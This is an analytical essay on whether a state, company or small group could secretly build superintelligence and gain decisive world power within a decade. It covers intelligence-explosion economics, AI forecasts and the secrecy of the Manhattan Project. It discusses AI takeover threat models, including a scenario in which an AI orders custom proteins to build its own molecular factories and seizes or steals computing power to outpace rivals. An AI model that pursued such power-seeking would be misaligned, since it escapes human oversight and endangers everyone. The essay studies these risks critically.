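# Could superhuman intelligence give one party decisive power, in secret, within ten years?

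## What exactly is being claimed?

The claim is that a single state, company or smaller group could secretly develop an intelligence so far above the human level that nobody could resist whoever controlled it. The work would take about a decade and be on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. This combines a forecast about technology with a prediction about politics. Parts of the claim date from the 1960s, but the whole requires much more to be true than any single part does.

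Discussion today is mostly about the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers train such a system by feeding a program enormous amounts of text, images or practice problems, while an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. The finished numbers are called the model weights. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers of the largest models install tens of thousands of these chips in data centres. A developer can use a working model for in-house programming and research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. A hidden project would have to rely on internal deployment, because customers would tell others about the model.

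### Superintelligence, advantage and singleton

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every living player is not a superintelligence, because it excels in only one domain. Transhuman intelligence is an older and wider term for any intelligence above the human range, including AI, emulations (software copies of human brains) and people with enhanced brains. A drug that made its users somewhat smarter than any human so far would produce transhuman intelligence but fall far short of superintelligence.

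The usual term for the power at stake is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. A party that could wreck civilisation, but would lose its own cities in the process, does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

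The holder of such an advantage might go on to create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. A party could also have the advantage and choose not to use it to dominate. According to KatjaGrace's account of the chapter, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use it that way. He also thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. That opinion lends little support to a ten-year deadline, because it gives no date and some of the routes he had in mind, such as the slow growth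 of international institutions, need neither secrecy nor a breakthrough.

The phrase "one party" also needs care. Copies of an AI could jointly outperform the rest of humanity but answer to many different owners, in which case nobody would have a decisive advantage. KatjaGrace notes that new technologies usually end up with many owners. Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, who can be a far smaller group. KatjaGrace grants that the United States might have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but thinks that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to keep control for itself.

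### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good published the founding argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the central passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The term "intelligence explosion" now covers any period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Good's passage doesn't mention rival projects or give a timetable.

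Rivals became part of the argument in a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, held mostly in late 2008 on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In one, Hanson describes an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. UberTool sells a few minor patents but plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. This plan is nearly the same as the covert project in the present claim, except that it relies on market share instead of armies. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

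Hanson's own test case was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without gaining control of anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a few brilliant ideas from one team are a poor substitute.

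Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what would be new. Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the brains that used them. He argued that science and writing have barely changed the human brain, which he called a "protected" level, whereas an AI able to rewrite its own design would have no such level. Hanson did not think that being able to make changes would give an AI the wisdom to make useful ones. The two agreed on many of the factors that would let one competitor pull far ahead. Hanson's list includes unequal resources, designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and how much information leaks from one competitor to another. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added, among other things, how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work.

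Yudkowsky later put the disagreement in terms of a number. In the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in December 1942, the key number was k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron went on to produce by splitting atoms. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1. At 1.0006, the Chicago reactor's output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

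For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k is well below 1, each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to find, and the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy, perhaps until output doubles in a month to a year, but the gains are spread across many systems and no single one accounts for much of them. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and gains are reinvested quickly, one system could race ahead of everybody else by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing more computing power. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from the analogy itself, and he gives no measured value of k for AI. The use of k is to illustrate how small a difference in returns determines whether there is a single winner.

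Bostrom's chapter argues that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between it and the others is large enough, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a short piece that KatjaGrace published with her summary. He wrote that new technologies normally spread to the whole world, or at most stay inside one country or coalition in wartime, so anyone who expects otherwise needs to explain why AI is unusual. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that a project need not out-produce the world if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller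 than the world's militaries. He did accept that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, which is why secrecy matters to the claim.

### Four conditions

The claim comes down to four conditions:

- The technology arrives within ten years.
- The effort stays hidden long enough.
- The lead lasts, where the lead is the calendar time by which the front-runner is ahead of the next project.
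- The lead is decisive.

Secrecy has to last "long enough", not for ever. The relevant measure is the detection time, which runs from the start of the hidden effort until a rival has evidence it will act on. If a rival hears a rumour in year three and dismisses it, it has not detected the project in this sense. Proof found in the last month may come too late for the rival to do anything.

The claim requires all four conditions to hold together. If a superintelligence takes eight years to build in plain view, rivals have eight years to race, steal or threaten. If a second hidden project is three weeks behind, the winner may soon have an equal. Even a two-year lead can fall short of domination if an opponent's nuclear weapons work as well at the end of it as they did at the start. Some of these outcomes would be alarming, but none would meet all four conditions.

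The probability of the whole is therefore a product, though not the simple product of four separate estimates:

P(all four) = P(in time) × P(hidden, given in time) × P(lead lasts, given both) × P(decisive, given all three)

Suppose each of the four conditions has a 50 per cent chance of holding. If they were independent, the claim would have a probability of one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If they tended to hold or fail together, the probability could be as high as 50 per cent, and if some made the others less likely, it could fall to zero. Separate estimates of the four conditions are therefore of little use without an account of how the conditions affect each other's probability.

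The clearest link is between speed and secrecy. If rivals have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the project in any given year, a three-year project has about a 51 per cent chance of staying hidden, and a nine-year project about 13 per cent. A shorter project is therefore easier to hide if the yearly risk stays the same. But a project in a hurry probably needs more chips and more staff, and outsiders can notice both. If this raised its yearly risk of discovery to 49 per cent, the three-year project would be no more likely to stay hidden than a nine-year project with a yearly risk of 20 per cent.

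Faster progress also makes a given lead in time a larger lead in capability. If two projects are six months apart and both double in capability once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. KatjaGrace reports that Bostrom makes the same point, saying that a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

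Secrecy helps a project keep its lead by preventing rivals from copying its work, which is the effect Hanson had in mind when he put information leaks on his list. But secrecy can also weaken the lead by depriving the project of customers. Christiano's point that a technology is more useful the more widely its owner deploys it suggests that this loss could be large.

### What there is to hide

People call a project "secret" when it tries to conceal its existence, its progress, or its methods, and a project can lose one kind of secrecy while keeping another. If a company rents out a chatbot, for example, everyone knows that the company exists, and anyone with an account can test what the chatbot does. The company's methods are still secret, because the weights and the details of the training stay on its own machines. If its staff are also using a much stronger, unreleased model, its progress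 is secret too.

A project is covert, strictly speaking, if rivals do not know it exists. According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom thought authorities might find very large projects easy to monitor but small ones hard to trace if their founders meant them to be secret from the outset. He thought a successful AI project might be quite small if most of the necessary insights were already published and a small team could put them together. Such a project would be a poor match for the comparison to the Manhattan Project, which suggests an effort whose size makes it both formidable and visible. Authorities can also overlook a project that nobody is hiding, for example if firms and academics resist the suggestion that their research is dangerous.

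A secret method is easier to steal when it is software. Another commenter, Larks, observed that a country that defects from a nuclear-sharing agreement has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while a defector from a joint AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives. The defector would still need chips to run the stolen software.

### When the ten years begin

The ten years could reasonably start with the first serious funding, when somebody commits money, people and chips to the goal, or when AI begins to do AI research. Bostrom's book has a stricter marker, the crossover, after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. KatjaGrace remarks that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. During that period, a hidden project has no obvious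 way to pull ahead.

The choice of start date can decide whether the same history counts for or against the claim. Suppose a project is funded in year 0, has AI doing a useful share of its research by year 7, and reaches superintelligence in year 12. It misses the ten-year deadline by two years if the count starts at funding, but meets it with five years to spare if the count starts in year 7. The time it has to stay hidden also drops from twelve years to five. For a project that is covert from its first day, the funding date is the fair start. The later date suits a known developer that goes quiet once its models begin to speed up its own research, but that developer can no longer keep its existence secret. An argument that measures speed from the later date, yet assumes nobody watched the chips and staff being assembled in earlier years, combines the known developer's shorter timeline with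 the covert project's secrecy.

The ten years have to include the time between building a superintelligence and gaining a decisive strategic advantage from it. That time depends on how quickly intelligence can be turned into physical or political power. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario it is short. The AI orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and soon afterwards has its own molecular factories. Anyone who expects the AI to need ordinary factories, and people to build them, would also have to count the years of construction within the ten.

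## Could superintelligence be reached within ten years?

Superhuman intelligence could come from enhanced human brains, emulations of human brains or AI. The best-known way of enhancing brains, selecting or editing embryos, would take longer than ten years. Even if a laboratory learned this week how to produce children who would grow up far cleverer than anyone now alive, the eldest would be only about nine when the ten years ran out. Better methods might produce even cleverer children, but those children would still take about twenty years to grow up.

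Drugs and implants for adults would avoid the wait, but none so far takes a healthy adult beyond the natural human range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions brain implants that would let people think and coordinate much faster, but only as a speculative example of what AI might help to develop, so AI would still come first.

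To emulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it in fine detail, work out how its cells and connections behave, and simulate them on a computer. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strongly each connection responds and how it changes with experience. Emulation could perhaps still arrive within ten years if AI sped up neuroscience enormously. But an AI that could do that would probably have made emulation unnecessary, which leaves AI as the only serious candidate.

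### How AI could speed up AI research

AI improves through better software and through more and better chips. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately. New chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Software would also suit a hidden project because it could keep improving without further chip deliveries.

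AI systems would first take over a growing share of research tasks, until they could do all of them. The developer would then run as many AI researchers as its chips could support. These researchers would make the software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them, or smarter ones, which would look for further improvements.

AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's.

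A large workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The number r describes the balance between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty. It is the number of times software performance doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

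Suppose a developer has automated all of its research, has a fixed stock of chips, and takes a year to double its cumulative research effort. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work. If r is 2, the first year's work has doubled software performance twice, so the same chips now run four times as many AI researchers, and they finish that work in six months. If r is 0.5, the workforce has grown by only about 40 per cent and needs 17 months.

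| r | Growth in software performance per doubling of effort | Months taken by successive doublings of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

The times in the bottom row never add up to more than two years, however many doublings follow, so the formula gives infinite progress by the end of year two. That can't happen in practice, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips have a maximum speed. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

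*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation alone therefore doesn't guarantee Good's intelligence explosion. A developer could automate every research task and still see progress fade, as in the top row of the table.

The main estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper's central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1.

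Chan and colleagues use the average of the central estimates to estimate the speed of an explosion. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every four and a half months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

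That result depends on several assumptions. The estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people who published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimate of r too high. Leaving out other factors, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, tends to make the estimate too low.

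### Would computing power run short?

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that argues against the objection, first states it in the form economists would use:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. Both equal 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a fixed number of chips limits the pace of progress, even with unlimited researchers. The limit is twice today's pace when ρ is −1, about six times at −0.4, about 32 times at −0.2 and about a thousand times at −0.1. When ρ is zero, there is no limit.

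Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, made the objection using a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. It concluded that an intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that manufacturing is a good guide. Economists have mostly observed ratios of labour to capital that vary by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio many thousandfold. Economists' figures also reflect the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can find ways to run each experiment with less computing power, whereas factory workers can't make their machines cheaper to run just by thinking.

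A sceptic can answer that only large experiments count, because small ones don't show what will work in the biggest models. If experiments must grow with the models, more efficient software doesn't help, because the models grow as fast as the efficiency gains. Forethought replies that this bottleneck should already have slowed progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so developers could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

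The reply is good but doesn't settle the question, because some algorithms help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that efficiency in the main stage of training grew about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If developers stopped adding chips, part of that growth might stop too. On the other hand, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithm.

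Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. In a second model, which accounts for the size of the leading systems, each is of limited use without the other. The conclusion therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

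Including computing power could also lower the estimates of r. The EA Forum's automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay describes a calculation in which computing power accounts for about two thirds of research progress. Adding researchers alone then brings only a third of the return, which puts r below 1, since a third of 1.9 is about 0.6. An automatic summary is weak evidence for the exact figure.

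Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, a shortage of chips would make little difference until AI had multiplied the amount of thinking that goes into research by about 100,000. Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 per cent, but describes its note as rough and open to revision. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments to test the key assumptions, for instance by assigning computing budgets to researchers at random. Until somebody runs them, the dispute rests largely on analogies with other industries and on data in which staff and chips grew together.

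### What AI contributes now

AI already does much of the routine work at the leading companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) to write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. In the same figures, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

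Spending at OpenAI shows a similar trend. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a company chart of the daily cost of coding agents for a typical researcher. The cost rose from close to zero in February to about 600 dollars by late August. These figures show that the companies find AI useful, but they don't measure how much faster research is going. If writing code takes half the time in a research project and AI reduces that time to zero, the project finishes only twice as fast.

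METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In 2023, the best systems could do research tasks that take people seconds. According to Chan and colleagues, they can now do tasks that take hours to days. Task length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. At the faster rate, a system that could complete a one-day task in October 2026 would be able to complete a task of 128 working days by July 2028. At the slower rate, it would manage a task of only eight working days. The forecast that AI will soon handle research projects lasting months therefore depends heavily on the more recent trend.

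Success in such tests doesn't always carry over to ordinary work, where goals are less clear and mistakes are harder to spot. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Another METR test looked at whether AI can advance research that people have already worked on intensively. According to the news site The Decoder, the test used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster through 82 separate improvements. METR gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each and started them from a late stage of the contest, after contestants had found most of the easy gains. The models made only small contributions. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further one per cent of speed, and spent much of that time on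 ideas that failed.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent in this kind of work to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows down again, however many robots the farmer buys. Only a taller robot could change that. The dispute is therefore partly about whether each new generation of AI can find ideas that the last one couldn't, or only finds the same ones more easily.

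Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and that research effort has lately had to double for efficiency to double. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort to keep the process going. They put this at 15 per cent more effort per point.

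The best available evidence falls short of that threshold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9 per cent per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be growing stronger.

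Both the 9 per cent and the 15 per cent are uncertain. The 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those eight would be 19 per cent per point. The 15 per cent threshold depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a tenfold estimate, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if nothing else changed. An estimate of 2.5-fold would raise it to about 18 per cent. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

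### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of rapid AI progress are hard to compare because they are about different events. The most direct ones appear in two essays by former OpenAI researchers. According to the introduction to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projects superintelligence by the end of this decade, and *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, projects it in 2027. Both forecasts rely on AI improving itself.

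Cunningham and colleagues cite two forecasts that include probabilities. In August 2025, METR published a panel's forecasts of whether effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, would start to grow three times as fast by 2029. The panel consisted of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted when AI would be able to build its own successor.

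| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| *Situational Awareness* | Superintelligence | By the end of the decade |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if the trend since 2024 continues |
| Clark | An AI system able to build its successor by itself | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| METR's experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20 per cent by 2029 |
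| METR's superforecasters | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8 per cent by 2029 |
| Forethought | Effective compute for training rises 100,000-fold in under a year, with no new chips | 10 to 40 per cent, with no date |

Clark's 60 per cent is compatible with the panel's much lower figures, because an AI could build a successor without human help but no faster than people do now. Clark would then be right, but effective compute would not grow any faster. The panel also answered before most of the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI described above. Clark works for a company that sells AI, so he can see unpublished work but also has a commercial interest in people expecting rapid progress.

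Only the two essays predict superintelligence itself. The system Clark forecasts would need to be as good as Anthropic's staff at building AI, but not necessarily at anything else. His 60 per cent would be the chance of superintelligence by 2028 only if such a system were certain to lead to superintelligence immediately.

### Fitting it into ten years

Superintelligence within ten years might not require an intelligence explosion. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, it will rise 100,000-fold in about ten and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, effective compute, the product of the two, would grow at least twelvefold a year and rise 100,000-fold in less than five years. Nobody has shown that this or any other amount of effective compute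 would produce superintelligence.

Growth in computing power may also slow, since electricity, money and public tolerance are all limited. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A government determined to pursue a secret project could override some of that opposition, but it would still need the electricity. Steady growth is also less likely than an intelligence explosion to give one party decisive power, because rivals can buy chips and improve their software too.

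An explosion would leave more time to spare. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within 17 months of AI being able to do all AI research. If AI could do that by the end of 2028, the tenfold increase would come by mid-2030. Full automation could come as late as May 2035 and still leave time for the increase within ten years of October 2026. But if r is below 1 with a fixed stock of chips, early automation brings only a temporary burst of progress.

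Faster AI research might also improve some AI abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that other work requires. An AI can test a change to a program in minutes and see whether it worked. It may therefore become superhuman at programming and mathematics while remaining mediocre at tasks with slow or ambiguous results, such as running a company or judging an adversary's intentions. Progress can also be uneven within AI research. If training requires two processes that each account for half its cost, and AI can improve only one of them, even reducing that process's cost to zero would only halve the total.

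A shortage of data could cause similar trouble. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this shortage by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, an attempt may require growing cells or treating patients, which AI can't do at computer speed. Large training runs also cause delay because they can take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model without starting again.

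Despite these delays, an AI might gain a great deal of power without being superhuman at biology. But the claim is about superintelligence, and the slowest necessary domain determines when that arrives. A project that automated its own research in year three could still spend the following years waiting for experiments in the physical world.

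## Has anyone kept a project this large secret, and for how long?

A project that took most of ten years to reach superintelligence would have to stay hidden for most of that time. The Manhattan Project, which people who think this possible usually cite, needed to stay hidden for only about three years, and the Soviet Union knew about it almost from the beginning. Most Americans, however, did not know that anybody was building an atomic bomb until after the project had tested one.

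### How the Manhattan Project worked in secret

The US Army took over the American bomb programme in the summer of 1942. Employment peaked two years later at about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). Other counts come to nearly 130,000. The programme cost about 2 billion dollars, five times what the science administrator Vannevar Bush had told President Roosevelt to expect. Four fifths of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which made the uranium and plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, received 4 per cent.

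These proportions help explain how the secret was kept. Most of the workers built or ran factories and didn't know what the project was for, because under a policy called compartmentalisation each learned only what the job required. Wellerstein recounts in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013) that the physicist Henry Smyth joked that, because he ran two divisions, the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Far fewer than 125,000 people could have told a spy the project's purpose, so the headcount overstates how hard the secret was to keep.

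Every worker, including the construction crews, signed a pledge of silence, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and censors read the mail. The project's first code name was "Development of Substitute Materials". Leslie Groves, who soon became the general in charge, thought this name would make people curious, so the Army named its branch after Manhattan, just as it named other engineering districts after cities. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, sent colleagues into the bars of Santa Fe to spread a rumour that the laboratory was building an electric rocket, but hardly anybody there seems to have cared.

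American newspapers censored themselves. In June 1943 the director of the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Gizmodo's longer list includes cyclotrons, heavy water and uranium. Editors who ignored the request faced a rebuke but no fine. But the request also revealed to every editor in the country which words worried the government.

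Wellerstein judges that the worst press leak came in March 1944. John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, returned from a holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a guarded government town of five or six thousand people. He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer. He also repeated rumours that each mechanic did only part of a job, that people had heard tremendous explosions, and that a beam was being developed to stop the engines of German planes. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The Office of Censorship prevented *Time* from following up the story.

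Smaller leaks were common. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project's official history counts more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

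### Who knew, and when

Congress paid for the bomb without knowing it. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy", and the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Several members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman and Representative Albert Engel, noticed the missing money and manpower. Engel threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House. Officials persuaded them not to pursue it and told a few senior politicians about the project so that they could approve later requests and quiet their colleagues. By 1945 many people in Washington had some idea of the project, and History News Network reports Wellerstein's view that it was something of an "open secret" there.

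The project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, but neither country tested that secrecy much. Wellerstein describes Axis spying inside the United States as largely stillborn and says that Axis intelligence missed several conspicuous leaks. Germany's physicists did consider that the Americans might be working on a bomb. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Werner Heisenberg later said that concern about an American bomb had made the Nazi government take nuclear physics more seriously. Yet when he heard about Hiroshima as a prisoner in England, he at first refused to believe it. In Japan, a committee of physicists working for the navy concluded in 1943 that not even the United States could build a bomb in time to use it in the war.

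The Soviet Union was looking much harder. Britain had studied the problem first, and in July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might take two to three years. Bush briefed Roosevelt on the findings that October, and Roosevelt approved a bigger American effort. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that Moscow got the report the same month from John Cairncross, a British official who was spying for the Soviets.

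The Soviet government did not act on this intelligence at first, because the German army was closing in on Moscow and a bomb was three years away. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap, because the material from his British spies seemed too good to be true. More evidence kept arriving. *A Bit More on Nuclear Espionage* (2020), a blog post, quotes a coded message that Moscow sent to agents abroad on 14 June 1942, which the historian Richard Rhodes published in *Dark Sun*. The message contained a report that the White House had decided to spend a large sum on a secret atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved the Army's construction budget three days later.

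The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had meanwhile reached the same conclusion without any stolen documents. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. No American scientist responded, and JF Ptak Science Books quotes a colleague's recollection that this silence helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were developing a bomb. Scientific Russia recounts that in 1942, while serving as a lieutenant, Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals, inferred that Western scientists were doing secret weapons work, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

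He was right about the journals. The editors of *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, held back relevant papers until 1946 (APS News, 2024). The silence was informative only because physicists in the field had been publishing freely until then, so a project that had never published anything would have left no such gap.

Stalin signed an order on 28 September 1942 to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. It is uncertain how much Flerov's letter influenced him. The Wilson Center credits intelligence about the British and American work and pressure from Soviet scientists, while Holloway stresses a report about German research. The resulting project was tiny. In May 1945, Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, were asking for just 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin did not make the bomb the country's first priority until 20 August 1945,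 two weeks after Hiroshima.

Detection time ends when a rival has evidence it will act on, so its length here depends on what counts as acting. Moscow had evidence the month Roosevelt approved the larger effort. It took a small first step about a year later and did not match the scale of the American project for nearly four years. That delay was due mainly to the German invasion and a police chief who distrusted his own spies, and little of it to better American secrecy. A future project could not count on its rivals having similar problems.

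### What the spies passed on

Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the work of several historians. The spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the staff.

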